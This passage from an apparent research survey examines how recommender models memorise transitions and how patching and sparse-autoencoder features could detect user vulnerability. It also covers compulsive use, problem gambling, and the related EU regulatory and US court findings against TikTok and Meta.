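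Ding and colleagues argue that much of TIGER's generalisation is memorisation of codes. Suppose nobody in the training data bought a particular pair of socks after a particular pair of running shoes, but many people bought other socks after other running shoes. If the two pairs of socks share a first code, and so do the two pairs of shoes, TIGER has already seen the transition between those codes. The researchers found a matching transition between first codes for over 99% of test cases. This is weak evidence by itself, because 256 first codes allow only about 65,000 transitions and the datasets have hundreds of thousands of interactions. Matches on the first three codes are better evidence, but they covered only a little over 5% of the generalisation cases on average.

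In a controlled experiment that supports the argument better, the researchers trained TIGER with smaller codebooks, which force more items to share codes. On average, generalisation improved by 10% and memorisation fell by 8%. Sharing codes evidently helps the model predict new transitions but makes specific ones harder to distinguish.

These are still findings about behaviour. A reviewer of the conference version, *On the Memorization and Generalization of Generative Recommendation* (2026), asked whether there was any evidence that the models exploit reverse transitions, or whether the category was only a way of sorting cases. The published reply to another reviewer reports a similar split in two more recommenders, but includes no analysis of any model's internals. SASRec's design offers a partial answer. It uses one embedding table for input and output, so when A is the last item, its embedding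 passes straight through the residual stream and adds roughly the dot product A·B to the score of item B. That product is the same in both directions, so a model that has learned the transition from B to A also gets some of the transition from A to B without separate training. Patching could measure how much of the score comes from this direct path.

Recommenders built on language models rely on memorized transitions even more. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on three sets of Amazon reviews in *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation*. More of its top five recommendations than TIGER's were items that had often come directly after an item from the user's history in the training data. Enlarging TIGER to a similar size did not remove the difference. In five of six settings, the language model's lead over TIGER was larger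 for users whose next item was one of these common successors. The model's general knowledge therefore contributed less to its lead than one might expect.

### Patching one film in a history

A patching experiment can trace how a single past choice reaches the recommendation. In the earlier film example, replacing *The Thing* with *Paddington 2* narrowed the gap between the scores of *Midsommar* and *Toy Story*, and a single patch reproduced three quarters of that change. A full experiment repeats the patch at every position and layer, always copying from the *Paddington 2* run into the original run. For a SASRec model with two blocks, the share of the change that each patch reproduces might look like this (the numbers are invented):

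| Copied | Position 1 (*Alien*) | Position 2 (changed film) | Position 3 (*Hereditary*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the input | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| After block 1 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| After block 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the values in this table are known before running the experiment. The first position can't attend to the film after it, so patching it never has an effect. At the input, the two runs differ only at position 2, and after the last block, only position 3 affects the scores. Only the other two cells are informative, so a useful next step is to patch smaller components, such as the output of a single attention head or of the feed-forward network.

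The choice of histories largely determines what the experiment measures. The two histories should have the same length, because SASRec pads on the left and a missing film would shift the positions of the films before it. *The Thing* and *Paddington 2* differ in genre, age rating and release year, so the result could reflect any of these. A researcher studying horror would choose pairs of similarly popular films that differ mainly in genre, and average over many users. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on the contrast, the size of the patched component and the output measure.

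Running the copying experiment in both directions also reveals when one head can back up another. Suppose two heads each carry enough information about *The Thing* to keep *Midsommar* high. Replacing one of them in the original run changes little, because the other still supplies that information, but copying one into the *Paddington 2* run could restore most of the gap.

In a model with semantic IDs, researchers should start by replacing all of an item's codes together. *Not All Branches Are Equal* (2026) finds that later codes have no stable meaning apart from the codes before them, so replacing only the third code could produce a sequence that matches no item.

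For a history of 200 films and a model with three blocks, the full grid has four rows, including the input, and needs 800 patched runs per pair of histories, which is cheap for SASRec. For longer histories and larger models, researchers can estimate every cell at once from the gradient of the gap M:

effect ≈ (x_original − x_other) · ∂M/∂x

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The method estimates effects by treating the model as linear around the original run, so the largest effects still need to be confirmed with activation patching.

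### What changes in HSTU

Meta's HSTU allows a contrast that SASRec does not. Because it reads actions as well as items, two histories can contain the same films and differ only in whether the person finished or skipped one of them. Its layers also work differently, which changes how researchers should interpret both patches and attention maps. In the version that Song and colleagues use, leaving out the mask that hides later events, each layer computes

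A = φ(QKᵀ)V and output = f(norm(A) ⊙ U) + input

where φ is a nonlinearity applied to each attention score separately, f is a learned linear map and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

In SASRec, softmax makes the attention weights across a history sum to one, so raising one film's weight lowers the others. Suppose three films have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and replacing the second film raises its unnormalised weight from 3 to 13. The weights become 0.05, 0.65 and 0.3. This halves the influence of the first and third films, although neither has changed, and the measured effect of a patch at the second position includes this reduction. HSTU does not use softmax, so the other two weights stay the same within that layer, but the normalisation that follows rescales the weighted sum and brings back a weaker form of the effect. Because HSTU's weights need not sum to one, an induction score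 of 0.3 has no fixed meaning, and researchers would have to compare each head's score with that head's usual weights.

The original HSTU also adds a learned term to each attention score, based on the distance between two interactions in the sequence and the time between them. Song and colleagues' equations don't include this term. It is computed from positions and timestamps, not hidden states, so copying a hidden state doesn't change it. To test whether the model responds to a quick return to the app, researchers would have to keep the items fixed and change the timestamps, or patch the time term.

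The vector U acts as a gate. The model computes it from the position that is reading and multiplies it, element by element, with the attention result A. If A is (3, 2) and U is (0, 1), the output is (0, 2), so the information in the first number is lost even though a heatmap would still show strong attention. Researchers should therefore patch A and U separately as well as together. The separate effects need not add up to the joint effect, because the two are multiplied. For example, if one history gives A = 2 and U = 1 and the other gives A = 1 and U = 0, patching both lowers the output from 2 to 0. Patching A alone lowers it by 1 and patching U alone lowers it by 2, for a total of 3 rather than 2.

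HSTU's layers have no separate feed-forward network either. In the document retrieval models, that component turned a query into a document identifier. HSTU must store its information about items elsewhere, in its embedding tables, attention matrices or final prediction layers, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that locates it.

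## What user data and platform evidence say about vulnerability and compulsive use

To look for vulnerability in a recommender's hidden states, researchers need a definition of vulnerability and a group of users who meet it. Usable definitions exist, but few users have been reliably labelled. Most evidence about compulsive use on large platforms comes from behaviour logs, company documents and court cases, and very little of it concerns the recommender models.

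### What counts as vulnerable

*Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) calls people vulnerable if their psychological characteristics make it particularly hard for them to choose freely and with the consequences in mind. These characteristics can be lasting, such as an anxiety disorder, or momentary, such as feeling anxious one evening. They matter only in some contexts. Low impulse control is a vulnerability when a game offers purchases, and excessive worry is one when a feed keeps supplying bad news. An auditor therefore has to test for each vulnerability in the settings where it matters.

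A platform can exploit a vulnerability without anyone intending it. People with depression may engage more with sad videos, and a system trained on engagement then recommends more of them, just as it would recommend more taco recipes to someone who watches those. But more sad videos could make the depression worse.

Strümke and colleagues propose three tasks for an auditor. The first is to check whether the training data contain enough information to model the vulnerability. Depression can show up as irregular sleep, for example, so a model that receives timestamps has more relevant information than SASRec, which receives only the order of items.

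The second task is to find out whether the model treats vulnerable people differently. An auditor could run a shopping recommender on data from people with low impulse control and from a control group, then compare how many in each group the model scores as likely buyers. If the data doesn't label who has low impulse control, a second model trained to detect it could supply the labels. A difference between the groups would be hard to interpret because people with low impulse control have probably bought more in the past, and a recommender that only counted purchases would also score them higher. The control group would therefore need similar purchase histories.

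The third task is to look for an internal representation. The auditor feeds both groups' data to the network and tests whether a classifier can separate the groups using the hidden states, as with the parenthood probe. Finding the concept in a late layer, or throughout the network, does not establish that the model uses it, although Strümke and colleagues say one can assume so. In Mamie and van den Bergh's film model, a probe responded fully to a change that barely affected the rankings.

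Strümke and colleagues report no experiments in their paper because suitable data are not available. They consider it too risky to create and store a dataset of people labelled as vulnerable, and suggest using synthetic data based on psychological descriptions instead. However, synthetic data can contain only the patterns that psychologists already know how to describe.

### Heavy use, habit and compulsion

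Suppose three people each watch short videos for three hours a night. The first is recovering from surgery and enjoys them. The second opens the app without thinking in spare moments but stops easily when a friend calls. The third has deleted the app twice, keeps reinstalling it and is falling behind at work. All three are heavy users and their logs could look much the same, but the second has a habit and only the third uses the app compulsively.

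Researchers measure heavy use in hours or sessions, without a questionnaire. A common measure of habit is the Self-Report Habit Index, which has 12 statements about doing something automatically. The usual survey measure of compulsive gambling is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions about the past 12 months. Each is scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. The six-item Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale covers signs such as failed attempts to cut down and harm to work or studies.

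These questionnaires differ in how well they can be checked against a clinical diagnosis. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural addiction as persistent engagement despite harm and with reduced control. Gambling disorder is a diagnosis in both major manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11. Gaming disorder is a diagnosis in ICD-11, but DSM-5-TR lists it only as a condition for further study. Neither manual has a separate diagnosis for compulsive use of social media or short videos, so researchers lack an agreed clinical standard for checking questionnaires about it. Eken and colleagues also describe behavioural addictions as fluctuating states more than fixed categories, so giving each person a single label is a simplification.

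### Estimating addiction from watch time

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, try to measure addiction from logs alone. In the economic theory they use, past consumption builds up a stock S that fades at a rate δ:

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + Cₜ

where Cₜ is consumption in period t. The stock has two effects. Under reinforcement, a larger stock makes further consumption more attractive. Under tolerance, it also lowers the person's baseline wellbeing, which produces cycles of craving and recovery.

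For each video in a session, Xu and colleagues fit

p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

Here C is the logarithm of the time spent on the video, and T is the discounted watch time of earlier videos in the session. The preference score p is a predicted click probability plus the share of the video watched. The coefficient a measures the initial benefit of watching, b measures how fast that benefit wears off, and w measures what earlier watching adds. They estimate all three by least squares and interpret w as the strength of addiction.

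One dataset contains about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform. The other covers 1,411 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, who saw nearly all of 3,327 videos. The average w was positive in both, but data from the shopping site Taobao, analyzed with the same method, showed almost no addictive pattern.

A positive w is weak evidence of compulsion. It means that people who have watched more get more out of watching, which is also true of someone absorbed in a good series. Tolerance would distinguish the two cases better, but detecting it requires a term in which watch time (T) alone lowers p, and the fitted formula has none. Watch time is also on both sides of the equation, because p includes the share of the video watched. A run of well-chosen videos could therefore raise both T and p even if the earlier videos did not increase the desire for later ones.

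The discounting is another problem. In their analysis of real users, Xu and colleagues give each successive video a tenth of the weight of the one before. If C is 2 for every video, T is 0.2 after one video, 0.222 after three and still 0.222 after thirty. The measure of "cumulative" watch time therefore hardly distinguishes a short session from a long one, so w can't show how a long session affects a person.

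One result suggests that w measures more than volume. It was near zero for people with fewer than 100 views, highest for those with 100 to 200, and moderate for those with more than 300. This property is useful in a candidate measure of compulsive use, but the experiments never compare w with users' own reports of losing control.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that young people and people with low incomes are more susceptible, but their figures don't establish this. The percentages for the three age groups (35.9%, 34.1% and 30.0%) add up to 100, as do those for men and women, so they appear to be each group's share of all users with a positive w. That share depends on how many of the group's members are in the data, so estimating risk would require the rate within each group.

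Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to simulate viewers, using the fitted formula as its reward. When they reordered the videos to show more varied categories, the simulated w fell from positive to negative. The simulator was trained on the disputed measure, though, and they did not test the reordering on a real feed. They also suggest that companies could use the simulator to keep adults watching longer without burning them out.

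In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) simulate users who learn by trial and error alongside a recommender that learns what they accept. They call a simulated user addicted if its behaviour departs from the optimal policy. More users became addicted when the researchers hid the healthy state from them. This result is about learning with incomplete information. The study uses no human data, so it provides no labels for real people.

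### Matching logs to questionnaires

A better test would ask people about loss of control and compare their answers with their logs. Gambling operators can do this easily because they record every bet and can send account holders the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). On social media, researchers can ask users to download and donate their data. In both cases, the people who agree may differ from those who decline, since people ashamed of their use may be less willing to take part.

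Clinically valid diagnoses are hard to get, so many mental health studies use online behaviour as a stand-in for them instead of giving people a questionnaire. Strümke and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ernala and colleagues, which found that models built on such stand-ins had poor external validity and warned against using them for clinical decisions.

Because problematic use is uncommon, a rule for detecting it can flag more false cases than real ones. Eken and colleagues estimate that about 6–7% of the world's population has problematic internet use. In a sample of 10,000 users, 6.5% would be 650 people. Suppose a rule based on logs catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It would flag 520 real cases and 1,870 false ones, so only about 22% of the flagged users would have a problem. A probe trained on those flags would mostly learn what the false cases have in common,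 such as working night shifts.

### What European regulators have found

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, the European Commission treats addictive design as such a risk, although the act neither defines nor expressly prohibits it. The Commission's cases therefore concern whether a company assessed and reduced that risk, not whether particular users are addicted.

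In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the act. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company disregarded indicators of compulsive use, including the time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Both notices cite risk assessments, internal data and documents, the companies' answers to questions, published research and interviews with experts.

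The two indicators are reasonable warning signs, but like watch time, they don't separate compulsive use from other frequent use. A teenager who opens an app forty times a day may be using it compulsively or may be reading messages from friends. TikTok rejected the February findings as "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

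In a third preliminary finding, in November, the Commission objected to TikTok's recommender itself, saying that the "For You" feed responds to interest in sadness, isolation or body image by showing more of the same. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* also reports the finding that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit request to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal.

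Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for the claim being tested, because anyone who controls what an account watches can observe how the feed responds. But the European Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't check the results. Such tests also can't show whether TikTok's model distinguishes a distressed viewer from a curious one who watches the same videos.

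TikTok may hold stronger evidence. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which revealed that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without the changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned people to that group at random, comparing them with everyone else would show how the changes affected viewing, and also wellbeing if someone had measured it.

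All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before any final decision or fine.

### What American courts have found

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used the platforms from a young age, with Meta responsible for 70%. The jurors were not unanimous. Half of the award was punitive because the jury found "malice, oppression or fraud".

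KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) goes further and reports that the jury believed the companies had deliberately built their apps to be addictive. Negligence does not require intent, so support for the claim of deliberate design has to come from the finding behind the punitive damages. On either account, the verdict concerns harm to one person. A jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and doesn't estimate how many people use the apps compulsively or how much a recommender contributes to that use.

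The plaintiff's lawyers had a legal reason to focus on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that claims about design can avoid that protection. The case therefore put less emphasis on which videos the recommender chose, the part interpretability research could examine. The evidence included testimony from the plaintiff and Meta's chief executive. In an earlier ruling in the California litigation, a court had admitted expert testimony on social media addiction (Batt and Dinçer, *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025).

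The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta argues that teenage mental health is too complex to be linked to a single app.

Many of the other cases have ended without a finding. Meta settled with 47 states in August, which stopped a trial over teenage addiction, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October, it settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Meta agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram, but settlements don't establish what caused the alleged harm. The large New Mexico judgments against Meta described in Cyprus Mail's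 *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) concern sexual exploitation and data privacy, so they are not evidence about compulsive use.

None of the public accounts of these cases, in Europe or the United States, describes anyone examining a recommender's weights or hidden states.

### Who may look inside the models

EU law gives regulators considerable power to inspect recommenders. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission and the national regulator where a platform is based can demand data needed to check compliance. They can also require the company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. Article 72 allows the Commission to order access to a platform's databases and algorithms. The text does not mention weights or hidden states, but a learned model is hard to separate from the algorithm that uses it, so an order could probably cover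 both.

Article 40 gives vetted researchers a narrower right to request data for studies of systemic risks. Detailed rules in force since October 2025 list examples of such data, including people's engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests. A stored user embedding arguably counts as data used to personalise recommendations. It is harder to argue that the right covers model weights, and harder still that it covers running new histories through the model, which steering and patching require. Companies can ask for a request to be changed if it would expose trade secrets.

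Researchers have struggled to get even the easier kinds of access. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Strümke and colleagues had argued in 2023 that only regulators could realistically obtain the models. The newer rules improve researchers' chances of getting logs and perhaps embeddings, but they would still need a regulator or a willing company to intervene on a deployed model.

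### Labels for a study of hidden states

Questionnaire scores are the best labels for such a study because they contain information that the recommender never received, but they are noisy. If two sets of answers from the same people correlate at 0.8, even a perfect measure of the underlying problem would correlate with one set at only about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8). Timing adds more noise because the PGSI covers a year, while a hidden state can change with every video, so a researcher would attach one score to hundreds of different vectors. Gambling has the strongest combination of an established diagnosis, a standard questionnaire and complete records.

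Night use, frequent app opening and Xu's w are easier to obtain because a platform can compute them for every user, but they make poor labels for a probe. A model that receives timestamps already has the information needed to compute night use, so a probe that predicts it may show only that the model represents time. Such a measure has to predict people's own reports of losing control before it can count as evidence of compulsive use.

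Logs of overridden time limits come closer to showing compulsive use than total hours do, because someone who sets a daily limit and overrides it every evening has acted against their own stated intention. This applies only to limits that users choose themselves. Instagram turns some time management tools on by default for teenagers, and dismissing an unwanted reminder is weak evidence of compulsive use. Even a chosen limit may have been too strict, or the person may have changed their mind.

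Companies may already have their own labels. According to a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017 and cited by Strümke and colleagues, the company used models to identify users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure". It is unclear how accurate those models were, and any probe trained on labels that a model inferred from behaviour would reproduce that model's mistakes.

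## Searching inside recommenders for features of vulnerability

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have named a feature for compulsive use, gambling, disordered eating or distress inside a recommender. Companies may have searched for such features without publishing the results. The nearest findings concern new parents, people who moved house, demographic groups and people who watch a lot. Nearly all of them come from *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, published in November.

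### New parents and people who moved house

Kozaczuk and colleagues searched the Amazon purchases of 5,027 people in the United States who had answered a survey about their lives. They counted each person's purchases in 1,864 product categories over six-month windows and gave more weight to unusual categories. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of summarising a large table, to compress the counts into 128 numbers for each person in each window. The SAE had 512 features, with about 23 active at a time.

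Claude Sonnet named these features, as it did for the film models, but with a different prompt. Because the vectors contained only categories and rough frequencies, it was told not to make claims about brands, prices or the timing of purchases. It was also told to describe what kind of people the shoppers were, including their life stage and household, whereas for the film models it was asked only about taste.

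The researchers then searched for people who had become parents or moved house in 2021. Of the 4,373 people with survey answers for that year, 5.2% reported a new child and 21.5% reported a move. These are the averages over the two searches:

| Method | Lift | AUROC | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 5.30 | 0.715 | 88% |
| FastICA | 4.75 | 0.713 | 93% |
| K-Means encoding | 4.29 | 0.676 | 74% |
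| Text embedding of category names | 2.13 | 0.636 | 100% |

At the top of the SAE's ranking, people who had reported the event were 5.3 times as common as in the whole group, averaged across the two events. Since 21.5% of people moved, even a perfect ranking would make movers only 1/0.215 = 4.65 times as common, so the figure for new parents must be higher. This is plausible because a baby changes what people buy in very specific ways.

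The result is weak evidence about what recommenders learn, because the SVD is not a neural network and nobody used these vectors to recommend anything. The searches also used purchases from 2021 onwards, so they detected an event from its consequences instead of predicting it. A person who has lost control of their viewing may leave no sign in their history as distinctive as a purchase of nappies.

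The choice of events probably favoured the method too. The survey also asked about events such as divorce and a change of job, but the researchers excluded these because too few people reported them or because they did not correlate with changes in product categories. This was reasonable for comparing search methods, but it means that the 5.3 applies only to two events that are visible in shopping data. Someone going through a divorce may be more vulnerable than someone who has bought a new sofa.

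The SAE's lead over FastICA is fragile. The SAE had the higher lift in all ten comparisons (five trainings of the SAE for each of the two events), but these comparisons used the same people and events. When Llama named the features from one training, the lead fell from 0.32 to about 0.03. Repeating only the step that matches features to the query could change the lift by up to 0.09. The experiment is stronger evidence that purchase counts reveal life events than that an SAE is needed to find them.

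### Guessing who likes which films

The searches for demographic groups on MovieLens are more relevant, because they used SASRec and BERT4Rec. The SAE's lifts were 2.00 and 2.06, so members of a group were about twice as common at the top of the ranking as overall. Its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.60, because the ranking was not much better than chance further down.

Searching by name probably explains part of the weakness. The features' names described film tastes, so the language model had to guess which tastes suited each group. A wrong guess lowers the score even if the user vectors contain the information. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on gender labels instead and had more success on the same film data, though with other recommenders.

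This problem would be worse for features of distress. Most people could name a few films that appeal to teenagers, but no comparable list exists for people who are struggling to stop watching, so a search for "compulsive viewers" by name would mostly retrieve the language model's stereotype of them.

### Features that track how much people watch

Heavy viewers match almost any broad query, such as "fans of Hollywood films", so features that track engagement volume make a search look more successful than it is. To identify these features in their MovieLens models, Kozaczuk and colleagues used a length-matched control, which compares a feature's top users with non-activating users who have the same distribution of viewing counts. They relabelled the feature "heavy-watcher engagement axis" if no genre or era was significantly more common among its top users after correcting for multiple comparisons.

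Suppose Claude has named a feature "classic thriller fan" because 15% of the films its top users watch are classic thrillers, compared with 10% for everyone. These users have each watched about 400 films. If classic thrillers also make up 15% of what other people with about 400 films have watched, the name describes heavy viewers in general, and the feature is relabeled.

A feature that only tracks how much people use an app is the most likely false positive in a search for compulsive use. Compulsive users tend to be heavy users, and activity seems easy to read from models that predict the next event, as Sakhno and colleagues found with bank data. Suppose that 500 of a film app's 10,000 users are compulsive, and that half of those 500 are among the 1,000 heaviest users. A feature that only counted films watched would then have 250 compulsive users in its top 1,000. This is 25%, five times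 the base rate of 5%, although the other 750 people may just like films.

But relabelling the feature as a nuisance could hide a real signal. *Detection of Problem Gambling with Less Features Using Machine Learning Methods* (2024) ranks measures of betting by how strongly they correlate with problem gambling. In one dataset, the number of games and of active days in the first 31 days after a customer's first deposit rank highest, with correlations of about 0.3. In another, the number of days with live betting ranks highest, at 0.48. Squaring these correlations gives about 9% and 23% of the variation, so betting volume is informative about problem gambling but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

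The control also can't establish that a feature tracks volume alone. It compares people who activate the feature with people who watched as many films but don't activate it. If activation depended only on the number of films, the second group would be empty. Something else must therefore separate the groups, whether noise, a slight difference in taste or a pattern in the order of viewing. Because the control compares only the genres and eras of the films, it would give a feature for loss of control the same label as a feature that only counts films.

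Small groups make the test more likely to overlook real differences in taste. Suppose 12 of a feature's 40 top users mainly watch horror, compared with 8 of 40 in the comparison group. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is also about 10 points, so the test would miss a real preference of that size. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it even harder to detect.

MovieLens records ratings, so a "heavy watcher" in these models is also just someone who rated many films, perhaps in one evening. The recommenders use at most each person's latest 200 ratings, so someone with 1,000 ratings has the same history length in the model as someone with 200. A search for compulsive use would need data with real viewing times and models that take those times as input. It should also keep the volume features and test whether they predict loss of control among people with equal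 use.

### Susceptibility to hate speech

In an earlier study, *Analyzing User Characteristics of Hate Speech Spreaders on Social Media*, Geissler, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2023) used a recommendation algorithm to estimate a harmful tendency directly. They examined which kinds of account reshare hateful posts on X, and wanted to separate the effects of visible attributes, such as the number of followers, from a susceptibility that users already had. They estimated this susceptibility by training a matrix factorisation model on who had reshared which hateful posts and taking the 64 numbers it learned for each user.

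A reshare depends on what the platform shows as well as on the person:

P(reshare) = P(user sees the post) × P(user is interested)

How often someone reshares hateful posts depends on their chance of seeing them as well as their susceptibility. Someone with a 50% chance of seeing a hateful post and a 10% chance of being interested reshares it 5% of the time, the same as someone with a 10% chance of seeing it and a 50% chance of being interested, although the second person is far more susceptible. To correct for this, Geissler and colleagues gave more weight to reshares of obscure posts. In the main version, they estimated the chance of seeing a post as the square root of the ratio of its reshares to those of the most reshared post. A post with a hundredth as many reshares as the most reshared one gets a chance of 0.1, so each of its reshares counts ten times.

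The estimated susceptibility barely improved the predictions. The researchers predicted what share of each user's reshares were hateful, first from five account attributes alone and then with the 64 numbers as well. The typical error fell from 0.0866 to 0.0863, which was not statistically significant. There was little data on each user to learn from, since the dataset contained 65,920 reshares by 61,961 users, barely more than one each.

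The researchers used the 64 numbers as a control variable and did not look for readable features in them. They also used "vulnerability" to mean a tendency to spread hate speech, not the difficulty in choosing freely that Strümke and colleagues describe. The problem of exposure also applies to compulsive use. A history full of gambling videos may reflect a person's urge to gamble, or a feed that kept supplying them. A model like SASRec receives only the items people chose, so it cannot directly separate the two.

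### Related work that stops short of a feature

Most research on the conditions themselves uses other data. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2022* (Mármol-Romero, Jiménez-Zafra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting signs of pathological gambling early from what people write. The system combined text embeddings with measures such as the amount of text and its emotional tone. It scored 0.808 on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and came second among 41 submissions. Viewing histories lack the direct statements that writing can contain, such as a person saying they have lost their rent money.

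Studies of overuse have started from a formula or a simulation. Xu and colleagues calculated "addiction capital" from watch time and did not look for it in a trained model's hidden states. Bolis and colleagues examined whether measures available to a recommender could predict overuse and addiction over time in simulated users. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) audits TikTok's mental-health recommendations from outside, examining how the feed responds to searches and to whether a user engages with such videos, avoids them or watches passively. Such an audit can show that the feed responds to signs of distress, but not whether the model represents distress.

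SAERec's filter, like the confidence filter in the MovieLens study, could also have discarded a relevant feature. In the filter's prompt, Xia and colleagues include preferences, product characteristics and purchasing motivations among the examples of a meaningful intent. A direction for shopping to relieve sadness might pass as a motivation, but one for regret after buying, which would be more useful to an auditor, could just as easily be discarded as noise.

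### A test for one recommender

A gambling operator would be in a good position to answer the question for one model if it used a SASRec-style transformer to suggest games and asked its customers to complete the Problem Gambling Severity Index.

In a hypothetical survey, 10,000 customers answer and 500 score at least 8, the threshold for problem gambling. The researchers save each person's hidden state from the day of the survey, so that later changes in behaviour cannot affect it. They use half of the respondents to develop the test and keep the other half, with 250 cases, for the final result. The SAE needs no labels, so they can train it on other customers.

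**Matching.** The researchers pair each case with a customer who scored below 8 but had a similar number of bets, total spend, number of active days and mix of games. They must not match on the hidden state, because that would remove the difference they are looking for. Some of the heaviest gamblers will have no match, so the results will not apply to them. The researchers should also report the unmatched comparison, since heavy gambling is partly a symptom of the disorder.

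They then fit a linear probe to the recommender's hidden state on the development half and apply it to the matched pairs in the other half. The probe has to beat a classifier that uses ordinary summaries of the same records, including bet times if the recommender receives them.

The researchers choose an SAE feature on the development half and test it once on the other half. The separate test matters because, with so many features to choose from, the best one could score well by chance. With 250 cases and 250 controls, the AUROC of a meaningless score varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.026. The best of 4,096 independent meaningless scores would therefore reach about 0.59, or somewhat less if most of their values were zero.

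A feature that correlates with the survey score may have little effect on the recommendations. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a study of demographic bias in language models, selects SAE features in two ways, by their correlation with a group and by their estimated contribution to the model's prediction. In SASRec's final vector, a feature's contribution to an item's score is the feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder column and the item's vector. The researchers could start with features that both correlate with the survey score and raise the scores of high-risk games, such as fast slot machines. They should choose the list of high-risk games before they see any results.

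The matched pairs also supply realistic values for an ablation that keeps the feature within its normal range. The researchers swap the feature's activation between each case and its matched control, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Suppose the swap lowers the average number of high-risk games in the cases' top ten from 4.0 to 3.3 and raises it among the controls from 3.1 to 3.7. If equally large changes to other features move both averages by only about 0.1, the model uses this feature when it recommends high-risk games. If the SAE may have split the pattern across several features, the researchers should also swap those features together.

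**Checking the recommendations.** Measuring the change in the hidden state cannot replace this last measurement. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave language-model recommenders pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's stated gender, age or race. The correlation between how much the hidden states differed within a pair and how much the recommended lists differed rarely exceeded 0.22. Steering reduced the difference in hidden states by a factor of up to eight, but made the lists more different in every condition tested. These models generate recommendations from text, so the figures may not apply to SASRec, but the gambling test should still measure what customers would see after all later ranking steps.

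A positive result at every stage would show that this recommender represents something associated with problem gambling beyond volume and taste, and that it gives affected customers different recommendations because of it. If the probe succeeds and the swap changes nothing, the information is present but there is no evidence that the model uses that feature. A failed probe would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack the information, encode it in a form a linear probe misses, or represent only the part of the disorder that the matching removed.

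### Why most flagged users would be false cases

Even a feature that passes this test could be poor at identifying which users have the problem, for the same reason as a rule based on logs. Suppose 5% of a platform's users have the problem, and a rule based on the feature flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 10,000 users, it would flag 400 true cases and 950 false ones, so only about 30% of the flagged users would have the problem. That is still nearly six times the share among all users. For half of the flagged users to be true cases, the specificity would have to rise to about 96%.

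A matched study can make the same rule look much better. With equal numbers of cases and controls, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity mean that 89% of flagged people are true cases. That figure is high because the researchers chose a sample in which half the people were cases. On a platform whose users resembled those in the example, it would be closer to 30%.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what happens to the people the rule flags. Offering all 1,350 of them an optional spending limit would do little harm to the 950 who don't need it. Closing their accounts or telling them they have a gambling disorder would be much harder to justify.

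### Protection and targeting

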